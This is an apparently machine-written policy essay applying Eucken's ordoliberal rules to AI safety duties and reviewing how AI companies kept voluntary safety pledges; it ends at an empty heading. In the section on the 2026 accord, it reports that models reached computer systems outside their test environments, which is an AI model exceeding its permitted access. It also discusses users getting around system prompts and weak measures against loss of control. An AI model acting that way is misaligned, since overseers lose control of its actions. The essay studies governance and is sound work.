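# Which AI Safety Obligations Should Be Binding General Rules? Walter Eucken's Distinction Applied

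## What did Eucken mean by rules for the economic order?

The German economist Walter Eucken (1891–1950) held that the state should set stable rules for all firms, and should neither steer particular outcomes nor bargain with powerful groups. The choice between these approaches, which governments faced with coal, iron and cement, was central to his work. Governments face much the same choice with AI safety obligations, which are duties on companies that build AI systems, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities before release or reporting a serious accident to a public authority. A company may take on such a duty voluntarily, an official may impose it on a single model, or a legislature may write it into a law that binds every company in the same position.

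### Eucken and the Freiburg School

Eucken was a professor at Freiburg when he and two jurists, Franz Böhm and Hans Großmann-Doerth, founded the Freiburg School in the 1930s, as Vanberg recounts in *The Freiburg School* (2004). Law and economics shared a faculty there, and the three men wanted both disciplines to work out which legal rules a free economy needs. They called these rules together the economic constitution. It included contract, company, patent, tax and bankruptcy law, and Eucken also counted informal business customs. They argued that the state should set and guard the rules of a competitive economy, a doctrine called ordoliberalism after *ordo*, the Latin word for order.

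Eucken was a liberal who disagreed with some other liberals. *Walter Eucken on Competitive Order at the Founding Meeting* (Kolev and Horn, 2022) translates the talk he gave in April 1947 to the Mont Pèlerin Society, a circle of liberal scholars brought together by the economist Friedrich Hayek. At another meeting of the society two years later, he clashed with Ludwig von Mises over monopoly and the role of government. Mises wanted an "unhampered" market. Vanberg explains that, on the Freiburg view, this term leaves most of the question open, because every market runs on some set of rules and somebody has to choose them.

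After the war Eucken became a close adviser to Ludwig Erhard, West Germany's first economics minister, according to *Walter Eucken's Principles of Economic Policy Today* (van Suntum, Böhm and colleagues, 2011). He died of a heart attack in 1950, before he could finish a lecture series at the London School of Economics. His main book on policy appeared two years later.

### How laissez-faire turned into interventionism

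Laissez-faire, the policy of leaving the economy to private initiative, prevailed for most of the nineteenth century. In a 1949 essay, translated into English as *The Competitive Order and Its Implementation*, Eucken (2006) credited it with large successes. Industry established itself in Europe, and a population that had more than doubled was better supplied with goods than ever before. But he rejected the usual picture of laissez-faire as an economy without a state. Nineteenth-century states wrote strict laws on property, contracts, companies and patents, and every business dealt with those laws daily. The states left the form of markets alone because they assumed that competition would appear wherever the law left people free.

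Eucken thought this assumption was wrong because sellers and buyers escape competition whenever they can. He asked why three bakers in a thirteenth-century town should compete when they could come to an agreement. Industrial firms had the same motive and better means. They formed cartels, which are agreements among competitors on matters such as prices or output. A legal system that enforced every freely made contract also enforced these agreements.

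Cartels and trade associations then gained influence over economic and legal policy and used it to obtain measures that strengthened their position. One of Eucken's examples was the German iron industry. A tariff does little for an industry that can already supply the whole home market, because competition among its firms keeps prices down. If the firms form a cartel, however, they can charge more because the tariff keeps foreign sellers out, so the tariff gave iron producers a lasting incentive to form one.

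For this reason Eucken called interventionism a continuation of laissez-faire. The state had become more active, but on behalf of particular groups, and it came to depend in part on the private power that its own patent, tax and trade policy had helped to create. Its attempts to control that power had little success. Germany issued a Cartel Regulation in 1923 while the rest of its commercial law still favored cartels. Eucken compared this to pruning the wild shoots of trees that the state itself was growing. Under a coal law of 1919, workers' representatives joined the management of the compulsory coal syndicate to give the public interest more weight, but miners then often agreed to higher coal prices in return for higher wages. Economists now speak of capture when firms bend regulation to their own interests.

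Eucken also did not trust organized industries to govern themselves. John Maynard Keynes had suggested in 1926 that progress lay in semi-autonomous bodies between the individual and the state, which would act only for the public good as they understood it. Eucken replied that the officials of such bodies serve their own group, and that the group grows more selfish as it gains power.

Vanberg cites the political economist Razeen Sally, who objected that the Freiburg scholars overestimated how readily monopolies arise by themselves and underestimated how many of them governments had created. If Sally is right, the first step in Eucken's account is weaker than he believed. The case for general rules still holds, and is perhaps stronger, because a rule that names no firm also prevents a government from handing out privileges.

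### Order policy and process policy

Eucken begins his remedy by dividing economic policy into two kinds. Order policy (*Ordnungspolitik*) sets the rules within which all firms act. Process policy (*Prozesspolitik*) intervenes directly to bring about particular results, such as a certain price, a certain volume of investment or a particular company's survival. Goldschmidt (2004), in *Alfred Müller-Armack and Ludwig Erhard*, quotes Eucken as accepting "State planning of forms" but rejecting state control of the economic process.

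Whether a measure counts as a general rule does not depend on how strict it is. Vanberg draws on Hayek's example of matches. A general ban on phosphorus matches for health reasons binds every match maker equally and leaves prices and quantities to the market. An order fixing the price of matches sets a price that the market would otherwise determine. Hayek added that a general ban may still be foolish, and that lawmakers have to compare its costs with its gains. They can use the distinction to choose what form a measure should take, but not to decide whether the measure is worth having.

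Eucken expected process policy to spread because every price depends on others. Suppose, for example, that coal sells at 25 marks a ton and the government caps the price at 20 to help households through the winter.

1. Mines that need 23 marks to cover their costs now lose money on every ton, so they cut production. Buyers want more coal than before, because it is cheap. Coal runs short.
2. Somebody has to decide who gets the coal, and the government opens a rationing office.
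3. To bring the costly mines back, the government caps the prices of pit timber and machinery. The shortage moves on to the sawmills and the machine works.
4. It holds down miners' wages too. Miners leave for trades without a wage cap, and officials begin to restrict changes of job.
5. Mine owners would sooner sell abroad at the world price, so the government introduces export licenses.

By this stage officials are deciding who produces what, although nobody set out to plan the economy. A government can stop at any step by accepting the shortage or lifting the cap, but stopping is hard because each new control looks like a sensible way to fix the last one.

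Order policy binds the government as well as firms. If a rule forbids subsidies to failing companies, ministers cannot grant them, and companies have less reason to lobby for them.

### The constitutive principles

Eucken sorted the rules he wanted into two groups. The constitutive principles are the conditions for a competitive economy to exist at all. Van Suntum and colleagues count seven:

- Prices must form under competition, so that they show what is scarce; the other principles serve this one.
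- Money must keep a stable value, or prices stop carrying reliable information.
- Markets must stay open to new sellers and buyers.
- Factories and other means of production belong in private hands, with competition to check the power that ownership brings.
- Firms and households may make what contracts they like, except contracts that restrict competition.
- Those who direct a firm must answer for its losses.
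- Economic policy must stay constant enough for people to plan over many years.

Eucken held that markets should be open, with almost no exceptions. Governments close markets with import bans, investment bans and licenses that depend on proof of need. Private firms close them with exclusive contracts, loyalty rebates and prices set below cost to ruin a newcomer. Sometimes the two work together, as when the state grants a patent and a cartel forms around it. Eucken conceded that firms inside a closed market may go on competing, as German tobacco suppliers did in the 1930s, but he still objected to closure because it makes a cartel much easier to form and hold, and because it cuts the link between industries. If the state forbids new machine tool factories, capital and labor cannot move there however scarce machine tools become, and an office directs investment that prices would otherwise have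 guided. He also wanted the state to forbid private barriers, because the legal right to open an aluminum rolling mill is worth nothing if a syndicate can stop a newcomer from opening one. He was ready to consider replacing the inventor's exclusive patent right with a duty to license the invention to any serious applicant for a reasonable fee.

Böhm did not go so far. In the critical essay *Zur Theorie der Wirtschaftsordnung*, Arndt (1950) pointed out that Böhm thought some restrictions on entry were necessary to keep competition going.

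Eucken discusses liability and constancy most fully in his posthumous book *Grundsätze der Wirtschaftspolitik* (Principles of Economic Policy, 1952). In its Czech translation, *Zásady hospodářského řádu*, Eucken (2004) ties liability to control. He argues that where shareholders are scattered and the board decides everything, board members should be liable for the results with their own property. Where the board carries out the orders of a majority shareholder, that shareholder should be liable. He considers the objection that directors often have too little money to make this worthwhile, and replies that their wealth often matters to creditors and that even a poor director runs a firm differently when his own property is at stake.

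Eucken saw the wish to limit liability as a close relative of the wish for monopoly, since each removes a control on the firm. A patent and a cartel agreement protect a machine builder from competition, and contract terms that exclude claims for defects protect it from liability as well. German tax law treated a parent company and its dependent subsidiary as one unit, which saved the group turnover tax, but jurists hesitated to do the same for liability, for fear of giving up an important legal principle. Eucken took this inconsistency as evidence of how strongly interest groups shape the law. He also claimed that every limit on liability starts a tendency toward a centrally administered economy, which is much harder to believe, because limited companies have spread almost everywhere and central planning has not.

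Eucken's argument for constancy starts from the interwar years, when firms in most industrial countries invested too little. He rejected as absurd the common explanation that the world had run out of good investments. Only about one percent of Europe's area, mainly in Belgium, Denmark and the Netherlands, had intensive agriculture, and bringing the rest up to that level would have required enormous investment. He blamed distorted prices and governments that kept reversing their policies. A manufacturer who cannot predict next year's tariffs, taxes or exchange rates will invest only in what pays back quickly. Eucken wrote that many businessmen in Germany in the 1930s invested only if they could expect their money back within three years, whereas under a steady policy they would have accepted fifteen or twenty.

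Unsteady policy also favored big business groups. A cotton spinner who fears the next decree spreads the risk by buying into a coal merchant, a machine works and a candle factory. Eucken concluded that the state should build a usable legal framework, hold to it persistently and change it only with caution. Arndt agreed with the principle but doubted that it would be enough, because investors' confidence also depends on factors outside economic policy.

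Eucken insisted that the principles work only together. Private property, for instance, does little good where patent law and limited liability suppress competition. Arndt noticed that this makes the scheme fragile. If the lack of one principle endangers the whole, Eucken needed to show that governments could put all of them into practice, and Arndt did not think he had.

### The regulating principles and the monopoly office

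Eucken's regulating principles are meant to correct defects that remain even in a well-built competitive economy. His 1952 book contains four. The state should control monopolies. It should reduce income inequality, for which he favored a progressive income tax. It should step in when a firm's accounts leave out costs that fall on others; van Suntum and colleagues note that his example was the destruction of forests in North America. And it should act where supply behaves abnormally, as when falling wages drive poor families to offer more labor, which pushes wages down further.

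Eucken's proposal for controlling monopolies shows how much intervention he would accept. He argued that some monopolies would survive even under the best rules, because one gasworks can supply a town more cheaply than two. He did not think public ownership solved the problem, because the state then earns money from the monopoly it ought to supervise and can use legislation against competitors, as Germany did when motor vehicles began to threaten the state railway. He wanted an independent monopoly office, subject only to the law, and thought it as indispensable as the supreme court. He wanted to keep it outside the economics ministry because interest groups could put pressure on it more easily there.

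Under Eucken's proposal, the office would dissolve avoidable monopolies and supervise the others under a single standard. A monopolist must behave as if it faced complete competition, in which no seller is large enough to move the market price. The firm may not punish customers who also buy elsewhere or charge different customers different prices for the same good, and it may have to accept customers it would rather refuse. Its price must balance supply and demand and equal the cost of the last unit produced, so a drug maker whose last unit costs 3 marks to make must charge 3 marks. If the firm neglects to modernize, the office may lower the price further, leaving it with a loss.

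These are severe measures, and they fall on one firm at a time. They differ from process policy because a published condition triggers them. Eucken described outward signs that would show officials competition was missing, such as a silk manufacturer keeping its prices up after raw silk has become much cheaper. A firm can know in advance which conduct will lead the office to intervene, and the office should not negotiate over it. Eucken accepted state intervention, but he distinguished intervention that follows from conditions laid down beforehand from intervention that officials decide or negotiate as they go.

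The distinction is not always clear. To fix a price, the office has to know the firm's costs, and Eucken admitted that managers supply imprecise figures that need strict examination. Officials still have to use a good deal of judgment in that work, however clear the standard is.

Arndt raised a more basic doubt about how vast the office's powers would have to be for it to hold out for long against the owners of the monopolies. Eucken expected few monopolies to remain once the competitive order was in place. Arndt replied that this reasoning was circular, since the office would have to start work in an economy full of them. West Germany's first attempts at monopoly legislation, then under way, did not encourage him. The country did pass a law against restraints of competition in 1957, which van Suntum and colleagues trace to Eucken's proposal. Its passage is evidence that such an office could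 be created, but does not prove that the office can withstand pressure.

### Industry's self-made law

Großmann-Doerth brought a different concern to the Freiburg program. In his 1933 inaugural lecture, he spoke of the "self-created law of the business community", by which he mainly meant standard contract terms. A trade association or large firm would print one set of terms and apply it to every customer. These terms replaced the civil code's rules on matters such as defects, delay and who bears the risk in transit, so merchants were subject to dozens of private laws of sale even though the state had enacted only one.

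Eucken quoted Böhm, who thought the resulting legal patchwork was worse than when each German state had its own code. The states had at least tried to be fair to both parties, while associations wrote terms that favored one side. Their arbitration clauses kept disputes out of the public courts, and proceedings against a cartel member who broke the agreement often resembled a private criminal trial. Großmann-Doerth concluded that whoever makes law, whether a government body or business itself, has a legislator's responsibility to the whole community.

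A customer who dislikes one firm's terms can go to a rival, if one offers different terms. A customer facing a cartel can't do this, so Eucken gave his monopoly office the job of reviewing the cartel's terms. Those terms could fill gaps in the statute but could not depart from it to the other party's disadvantage.

### Four terms from AI

AI companies also write rules for themselves. A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write, program and answer questions across many fields, though each law defines the term differently. Such a company may publish a company safety framework, a document that lists the dangerous capabilities it tests for and describes what it will do if it finds them. If the framework is backed only by the company's promise, it is a voluntary commitment, meaning that breaking it carries no legal penalty of its own.

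A test for dangerous capabilities checks what a model can do when someone misuses it or when it acts without supervision. Testers might check whether it gives a layperson real help toward making a biological weapon, or whether it can break into a protected computer network. They then compare the result with a danger level that the developer or a regulator described beforehand.

An official who uses such results to decide what one developer may do with one model, without a rule published in advance, is making a case-by-case intervention. A general rule states the duty in advance for every firm in a defined position, without naming any. Lawmakers often define this position by a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a legal duty applies. They measure computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication. A developer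 can estimate a model's training computation before training begins, and so can tell whether the duty will apply.

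## Does Eucken's distinction fit AI safety?

Eucken distinguished order policy from process policy by asking whether a measure applied to every firm in the same position or singled one out. People who argue about AI safety often draw a different distinction, between hard law and voluntary commitments. Either of Eucken's kinds of measure may or may not be legally binding, so the two distinctions together divide AI safety duties into four groups.

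| | Every firm in the same position | One firm |
|---|---|---|
| Binding | Statute: the EU AI Act | Order: a European authority tells one provider to withdraw its AI system from the market |
| Not binding | Common pledge: the safety principles that leading AI companies accepted at the White House in 2023 | Private agreement: OpenAI's 2024 agreement to give the US AI Safety Institute access to its new models |

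The statute comes closest to what Eucken wanted, and the private agreement is furthest from it because a government and a powerful company settle the terms between themselves. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, announced separate agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. Such agreements can start quickly and need no new law. But the terms may differ from firm to firm, and a newcomer cannot look up what the government will ask of it.

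A common pledge treats its signatories alike but does not bind a company that declines to sign. The business ethicist Manuel Wörsdörfer counts the White House principles among the many AI ethics documents that lack the force of law. These documents agree on values to a surprising degree. *AI Ethics and Ordoliberalism 2.0* (Wörsdörfer 2023) cites a review of 36 prominent ones, all of which mentioned fairness and 97 percent of which mentioned accountability. Wörsdörfer finds their wording often too vague to apply, and most provide no means of enforcement. *Artificial Intelligence as a Socio-Economic Dilemma* (Hedfeld 2026) adds that stating what people ought to value does not make responsible behavior profitable. A developer that delays a model for extra tests may lose customers to a rival that skips them, even if both signed the same pledge.

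An order to a single firm can still apply a general rule. Under the EU AI Act, authorities can make a provider withdraw or recall a system if the provider's own corrections have not made it comply with the law. The order names one firm, but it follows from a published condition, as the decisions of Eucken's monopoly office would have done. Without such a condition, it would be a case-by-case intervention.

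The line between binding and voluntary duties is also unclear. Wörsdörfer (2023) examined the draft Act in *The E.U.'s Artificial Intelligence Act*. He praised its binding character but objected that providers would largely assess themselves. A provider would decide whether its software counted as an AI system, whether it might cause harm and how to meet the requirements. A binding duty that firms assess themselves may leave them almost as free as a voluntary pledge would.

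Some voluntary rules, however, are hard to refuse. Firms may ignore the technical standards that European standards bodies write for AI, but the law presumes that a firm following the officially recognized ones complies with the Act. Küsters and Wörsdörfer (2024) therefore expect these standards to become compulsory in practice (*In Search of "Laws of Robotics"*, a study for the think tank Centre for European Policy).

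### Competition rules and safety duties

Eucken designed his rules to protect competition and limit power, whereas most AI safety duties are meant to prevent harm to third parties. For example, a law that makes developers test whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon protects people who neither sell nor buy the model. Eucken dealt with harm to third parties under his regulating principles, and a market for AI models can have competing sellers, free prices and open entry without safety tests. Most safety duties are therefore not constitutive in his sense.

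Liability is an exception, because Eucken made it one of the conditions for a competitive economy. A developer that must pay for the damage its model causes has a reason to test the model even if no statute requires it. Eucken also used the principle to criticize careless regulation, because when a badly designed rule harms a firm, the loss falls on the owners rather than on the officials who wrote the rule.

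Under Eucken's scheme, supporters of a safety duty have to show a harm that competition and liability leave uncorrected. They also have to consider how the duty affects the constitutive principles, above all open markets. If a mandatory test cost $20 million per model, the largest developers would hardly notice the expense, but it could keep a small competitor out, and the large firms might support the duty for that reason.

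Wörsdörfer applies Eucken's principle on harm to third parties to data centers' energy use, greenhouse gas emissions and electronic waste, and suggests remedies such as carbon taxes and emissions trading. The same reasoning covers accidents and misuse, which also harm outsiders, but that harm is much harder to price. An inspector can measure a power plant's emissions, while nobody can say precisely how likely a particular model is to help cause an epidemic. Lawmakers therefore have to rely more on duties to test, report and take precautions.

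The EU emissions trading system, in which companies need tradable permits for what they emit, also suggests that a rule can reduce harm without meeting every ordoliberal standard. Justus Enninga found that the system departed from the ordoliberal criteria of generality, abstraction and certainty, but that emissions still fell measurably (reported in Daou, Horn and colleagues, 2025, *New directions in research on ordoliberalism*). He took this as a reason to refine the rules, not to give officials broad discretion.

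Eucken's distinction fits AI safety better for those who see AI mainly as a problem of power. Küsters (2025), in *The Algorithmic Hand*, argues that companies with leading language models could soon control access to information, know each user's preferences and decide which values the answers favor. Böhm and Großmann-Doerth worried about private firms that combined economic power with the power to set norms, and Küsters believes language models combine the two. On this view, some AI rules would protect the competitive order itself.

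His argument supports merger control and fair access to the ways a chatbot ranks sources, but gives little support to tests for weapons-related abilities. Küsters also notes that cheaper and more open models have made the market less dependent on a single supplier than it seemed two years earlier, which weakens the fear of lasting dominance.

The two concerns can call for different thresholds. Küsters considers the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP too narrow because a model can influence what people buy and believe even if its training took little computation. The number of people who rely on a model might be a better measure for his purpose. Training computation is a more sensible starting point for dangers that come mainly with the most capable models. Lawmakers have to settle which harm a rule addresses before they can decide which firms are in the same position.

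### Ordoliberal proposals for AI

Wörsdörfer's most Euckenian criticism of the draft EU Act concerns private bodies that exercise public power. He objected that industry representatives have great influence in the standards organizations, while consumer groups often lack the money and expertise to take part. Some providers would have to submit their systems to private assessors called notified bodies, which have an incentive to please the companies they examine because those companies pay their fees. Wörsdörfer saw a risk of capture in both arrangements. The same worry applies whenever the developer of a frontier model chooses and pays the external assessor.

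He also thought the draft gave public authorities too little capacity. The European Commission expected enforcement to require one to 25 extra full-time staff in each member state, and he counted seven types of oversight institution whose relations were unclear. The draft gave people harmed by an AI system no right to complain to the authorities. His remedies included mandatory independent audits of every high-risk system, a complaints procedure and larger budgets.

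These criticisms of the draft are reasonable, but several of them don't require Eucken's framework. Understaffing, for example, weakens any law. The framework is most useful for explaining why weak enforcement favors particular groups. An authority without its own experts has to rely on the companies it supervises for expertise, and those companies can then influence its decisions.

Wörsdörfer's proposed "digital bill of rights" goes well beyond Eucken. Its nine principles are human rights, privacy, harm prevention, non-discrimination, fairness, transparency, accountability, democracy and sustainability. Principles this general are aims for a legislature, because a company told to respect fairness would still not know what it had to do.

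Wörsdörfer wants governments to apply the principles through AI legislation and competition policy, and his competition proposals are much more definite. For instance, authorities would presume that a merger is illegal if it could concentrate a market further, unless the companies prove that it would not reduce competition or that its public benefits outweigh the harm. This resembles Eucken's method, because firms know the condition in advance and the burden of proof does not depend on an official's goodwill.

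Küsters and Wörsdörfer apply the idea of rules of the game to the software itself. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a developer gives a model for every conversation. They compare it to an economic constitution because it sets limits on what the model may do. They suggest wording for all nine principles and consider making it compulsory at EU level. Under the prompt on harm prevention, for example, the model must "consider unknown risks and unintended consequences" before it answers.

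They prefer prompts to mandatory evaluations partly because they regard evaluations as retrospective. That is a weak objection to tests before release, which can reveal a dangerous ability while the developer can still withhold the model. Their complaint that evaluations may rest on opaque standards written by private bodies is more persuasive. They admit that users find ways around system prompts and that more research is needed on making models follow these prompts. They also mention the risk that governments could use techniques for locking rules into a model to censor it.

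Another difficulty is that a compulsory prompt would govern the developer's own service, but users of a downloaded copy could delete it. Küsters describes an experiment that illustrates the problem with R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that people can run on their own computers. Asked whether Taiwan is a nation state, R1 gave a nuanced answer on a laptop and a vaguer one through DeepSeek's official app. The company's filters and instructions had changed the answer, and anyone running the model at home could do without them.

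Compulsory prompts are general in that they name no particular firm. But they prescribe the technical means of safety rather than the result or the duty to achieve it, so a developer with a better safeguard would still have to use the official wording.

### The charge that ordoliberalism is undemocratic

Critics accuse ordoliberalism of distrusting democracy. The Freiburg scholars wanted a strong state that could resist interest groups, and rules that bind elected governments leave voters with fewer decisions. In a 1932 essay, Eucken partly blamed democratization for the crisis of capitalism, because he thought it had opened the state to the demands of organized groups. He later proposed a monopoly office subject only to the law. Someone who followed this thinking closely might hand AI safety to a committee of experts and exclude the public.

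Defenders answer that a general rule normally has to pass through a legislature, where opponents can argue against it in public and a later majority can amend it. Economists may recommend rules, but lawmakers still have to choose between competing aims, such as more innovation and less risk. Case-by-case intervention often gives voters less influence. Wörsdörfer points out that officials and interest groups make many such decisions in private, and that voters have seldom elected the groups involved.

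In *Liberale Ordnungspolitik im demokratischen Diskurs*, Wegner concedes more to the critics. Economists who give policy advice in Eucken's tradition assume that good rules are legitimate because they raise welfare, whereas Wegner insists that economic policy in a democracy must rest on citizens' consent. He expects voters' beliefs and preferences to change the rules that economists consider best. An AI safety rule would also need citizens' consent, even if every expert agreed that it reduced risk.

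The defense is convincing for rules whose content a legislature decides. It is much less convincing when a statute sets only a broad aim and leaves the details to an independent office or a standards body. The EU draft is an example, and Wörsdörfer himself criticizes it for giving the European Parliament no binding veto over the technical standards.

Küsters and Wörsdörfer recommend regular citizens' assemblies to give their proposed prompts democratic support. They describe an experiment in which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to vote on rules for an AI model or suggest new ones. The developers still decided how to interpret and apply the answers, and only Americans took part, although people use such models worldwide. Lawmakers can use an assembly to learn what the public wants, but they remain responsible for the rule.

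### A five-part test for general rules

Eucken never wrote a checklist for safety duties. The following test is an original reading of his principles, and another reader might weigh them differently. A duty suits a general rule if it meets five conditions:

1. Lawmakers can state it before the case arises. A developer should be able to read the law while planning a model and know what it will have to do. Eucken's demand for steady policy requires this, and so does his insistence that published conditions should trigger intervention.
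2. An outsider can check it. Eucken likewise wanted his monopoly office to look for outward signs. If only the developer can tell whether it has complied, the duty works much like a promise.
3. It falls equally on all firms in the same position. A published threshold may exempt small developers. A minister may not exempt one company because it has promised to build a data center in the right region.
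4. It stays valid over several model generations. Eucken wanted policy to stay constant for many years, while AI developers may replace a model within months. If a rule depends on the features of current models, legislators must keep rewriting it, and lobbyists get a new opportunity each time.
5. It leaves the method to the firm. This follows from Eucken's rejection of process policy. Developers may find better safeguards than lawmakers know of, and they have less reason to look if the law prescribes one.

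The criteria that Daou and colleagues mention (generality, abstraction and certainty) partly overlap with those in the test. The test lists outside checks separately because outsiders can see little of how a developer trains and tests a model, and durability because the technology changes fast.

Suppose a law required every developer above a compute threshold to test each new model on the same 200 chemistry questions, and banned the release of any model that answered more than 150 correctly. Lawmakers could state this duty in advance, an inspector could repeat the test, and every developer above the threshold would face the same limit. But the duty would soon be outdated, because ordinary progress would enable harmless models to answer more than 150 questions correctly. The law would also tie developers to one method of testing.

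The legislature could instead require each developer to assess whether its model gives a layperson real help toward making a chemical weapon, and to record its reasoning. That duty would remain applicable through several generations of models and allow for better tests. But compliance would be harder to check, because two competent assessors might disagree about what counts as real help. Lawmakers will often have to accept some uncertainty of this kind to make a rule last.

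Few duties will meet all five conditions perfectly, and meeting them does not guarantee that a duty's benefits outweigh its burdens. A duty that fails may still be necessary, for instance because a danger has appeared that nobody could have described in advance. Someone then has to use judgment, and the law can at least specify who decides, what evidence they must consider, and how a developer or a member of the public can challenge the decision.

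## How well have AI companies kept their voluntary safety commitments?

AI companies have kept their voluntary safety commitments unevenly. On the public evidence, six large American companies kept at least about two thirds of the promises they made to the White House in 2023, while nearly all the other signatories carried out half or less. Most companies that promised in 2024 to publish a safety framework did so, but several have since loosened theirs. It is too early to judge the pledge that six companies signed in September 2026.

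### The pledges of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI accepted eight commitments at the White House. Eight more companies, including IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The first commitment was red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its dangers before release (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*). The companies also promised to share information about risks, to reward outsiders who report flaws, and to protect their model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model. The other four commitments covered marking AI-generated sound and images, reporting publicly on what each model can do, researching risks to society, and using AI on problems such as climate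 change and cancer.

The signatories said they would keep these commitments until regulation covered the same issues. Much of the wording was loose. For example, companies would "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", but nobody defined how much power those teams needed.

The next large pledge came at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where twenty companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) quotes their promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) also committed them to assign staff and resources to the work and to be suitably open with governments and other outsiders.

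According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, each signatory of the Seoul pledge was to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France in February 2025. Nine months after that deadline, eight of the twenty had still published nothing, including all three Chinese signatories. The other twelve had formally kept their promise, but a company that chooses its own thresholds can do so by setting them high.

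### The Joint Commitment of September 2026

On September 29, 2026 President Donald Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", also known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Three of the six had recently disclosed that their models had reached computer systems outside the test environment. Anthropic alone had reported four cases, as Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The accord has four points:

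1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

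These duties are narrower and more concrete than those of 2023, but the White House announced no means of enforcing them. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, replied that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers could reduce the risks.

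The signatories and the administration disagreed about how much the accord had settled. The signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to put the measures into law. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start", whereas Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the matter as largely finished, according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

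Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly proposed the accord to Trump at a state dinner and then drafted it. Microsoft and Amazon attended the signing meeting but did not sign, as Stan (2026) reports in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*. Großmann-Doerth described similar arrangements, in which powerful firms wrote the rules for their own trade. No legislature examined the accord's four points, and two large competitors are not bound by them. The points may still be good, since a developer probably knows better than most officials which controls are practical.

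The accord had no deadlines until December 3, 2026, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. They agreed to form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by December 31. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027. According to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each company "will aim to have" its board committee meet by that same day.

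These dates make the pledge easier to check, since anyone can ask on January 1 whether a company has an auditor. However, the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. A company could meet the auditor deadline by signing a contract, even if the first assessment took years. The White House also decided not to publish the government's framework for testing models before release, as Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Outsiders therefore cannot compare the companies' new standards with that framework.

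News of another pledge came a day after the December meeting. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft were among the companies that accepted the ten Dumfries House Principles, which a British foundation drafted after King Charles III invited developers to Scotland (LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*). Microsoft accepted these broad principles within weeks of declining the more specific American accord.

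### Studies of compliance

Wang and colleagues scored all 16 signatories of the 2023 commitments. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a program to detect insider threats. A company earned a point only if it had published evidence by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs, agreed on about 76 percent of them, and settled the rest with their coauthors.

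| Company or group | Share of indicators met |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Microsoft | 73% |
| Amazon and Meta | 67% each |
| Average of all 16 | 53% |
| Apple | 13% |

The six highest scorers were also the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety. The other ten averaged 41 percent.

Companies scored lowest on the security of model weights, where they averaged 17 percent and eleven scored zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government. No company earned the point for helping citizens understand the technology.

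A zero in this study means the researchers found no public evidence, so a company with a zero may still have good security that it prefers not to describe. Some signatories also do little model development, so the promise to protect model weights fit them poorly from the start. But although no company met every indicator for weight security, each indicator was met by at least one company, so companies could disclose more.

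Some of the high scores make the companies look better than they should. The average for marking AI-generated sound and images was 92 percent, partly because companies that make no such models passed automatically. All 16 companies reported what their models can do, but they have commercial reasons to do that anyway. The study therefore cannot show how much the pledges changed the companies' behavior. The first seven signatories averaged 69 percent and the next eight 45 percent. The researchers suspect this is because the early group's business practices fitted the commitments better.

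Companies have also broken promises that were easy to keep. Google had committed to public reporting, but it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, the document that describes a model's abilities and tests. *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* uses this case to argue that the public cannot verify compliance when a developer reports mainly to its own internal bodies.

The frameworks that followed the Seoul summit received a harsher review. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), by Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the organization SaferAI, grades twelve of them against 65 criteria, most adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 percent, with Anthropic highest at 34 percent and Cohere lowest at 8 percent.

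Nine of the twelve companies scored zero on searching for unidentified kinds of risk. All twelve scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would accept, because they used words such as "severe" and "acceptable", which outsiders cannot measure. The median score for measures against losing control of a model was 6 percent. No company promised to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference, which matters because six companies have now agreed to hire external auditors.

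The criteria behind these percentages are demanding. Aviation and nuclear safety had decades to develop, and some of the methods the criteria require may not exist yet for AI. A more telling figure is 54 percent, which a company would score if it matched the best existing practice among its peers on every criterion. Most frameworks fall far short of what some competitor has already promised. But the study measured only promises, and a company that promises little may still be careful in practice.

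Researchers know least about whether developers follow their own frameworks. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), outside assessments of compliance are still limited, partly because companies publish little and there is no standardized external audit.

### How companies revised their own frameworks

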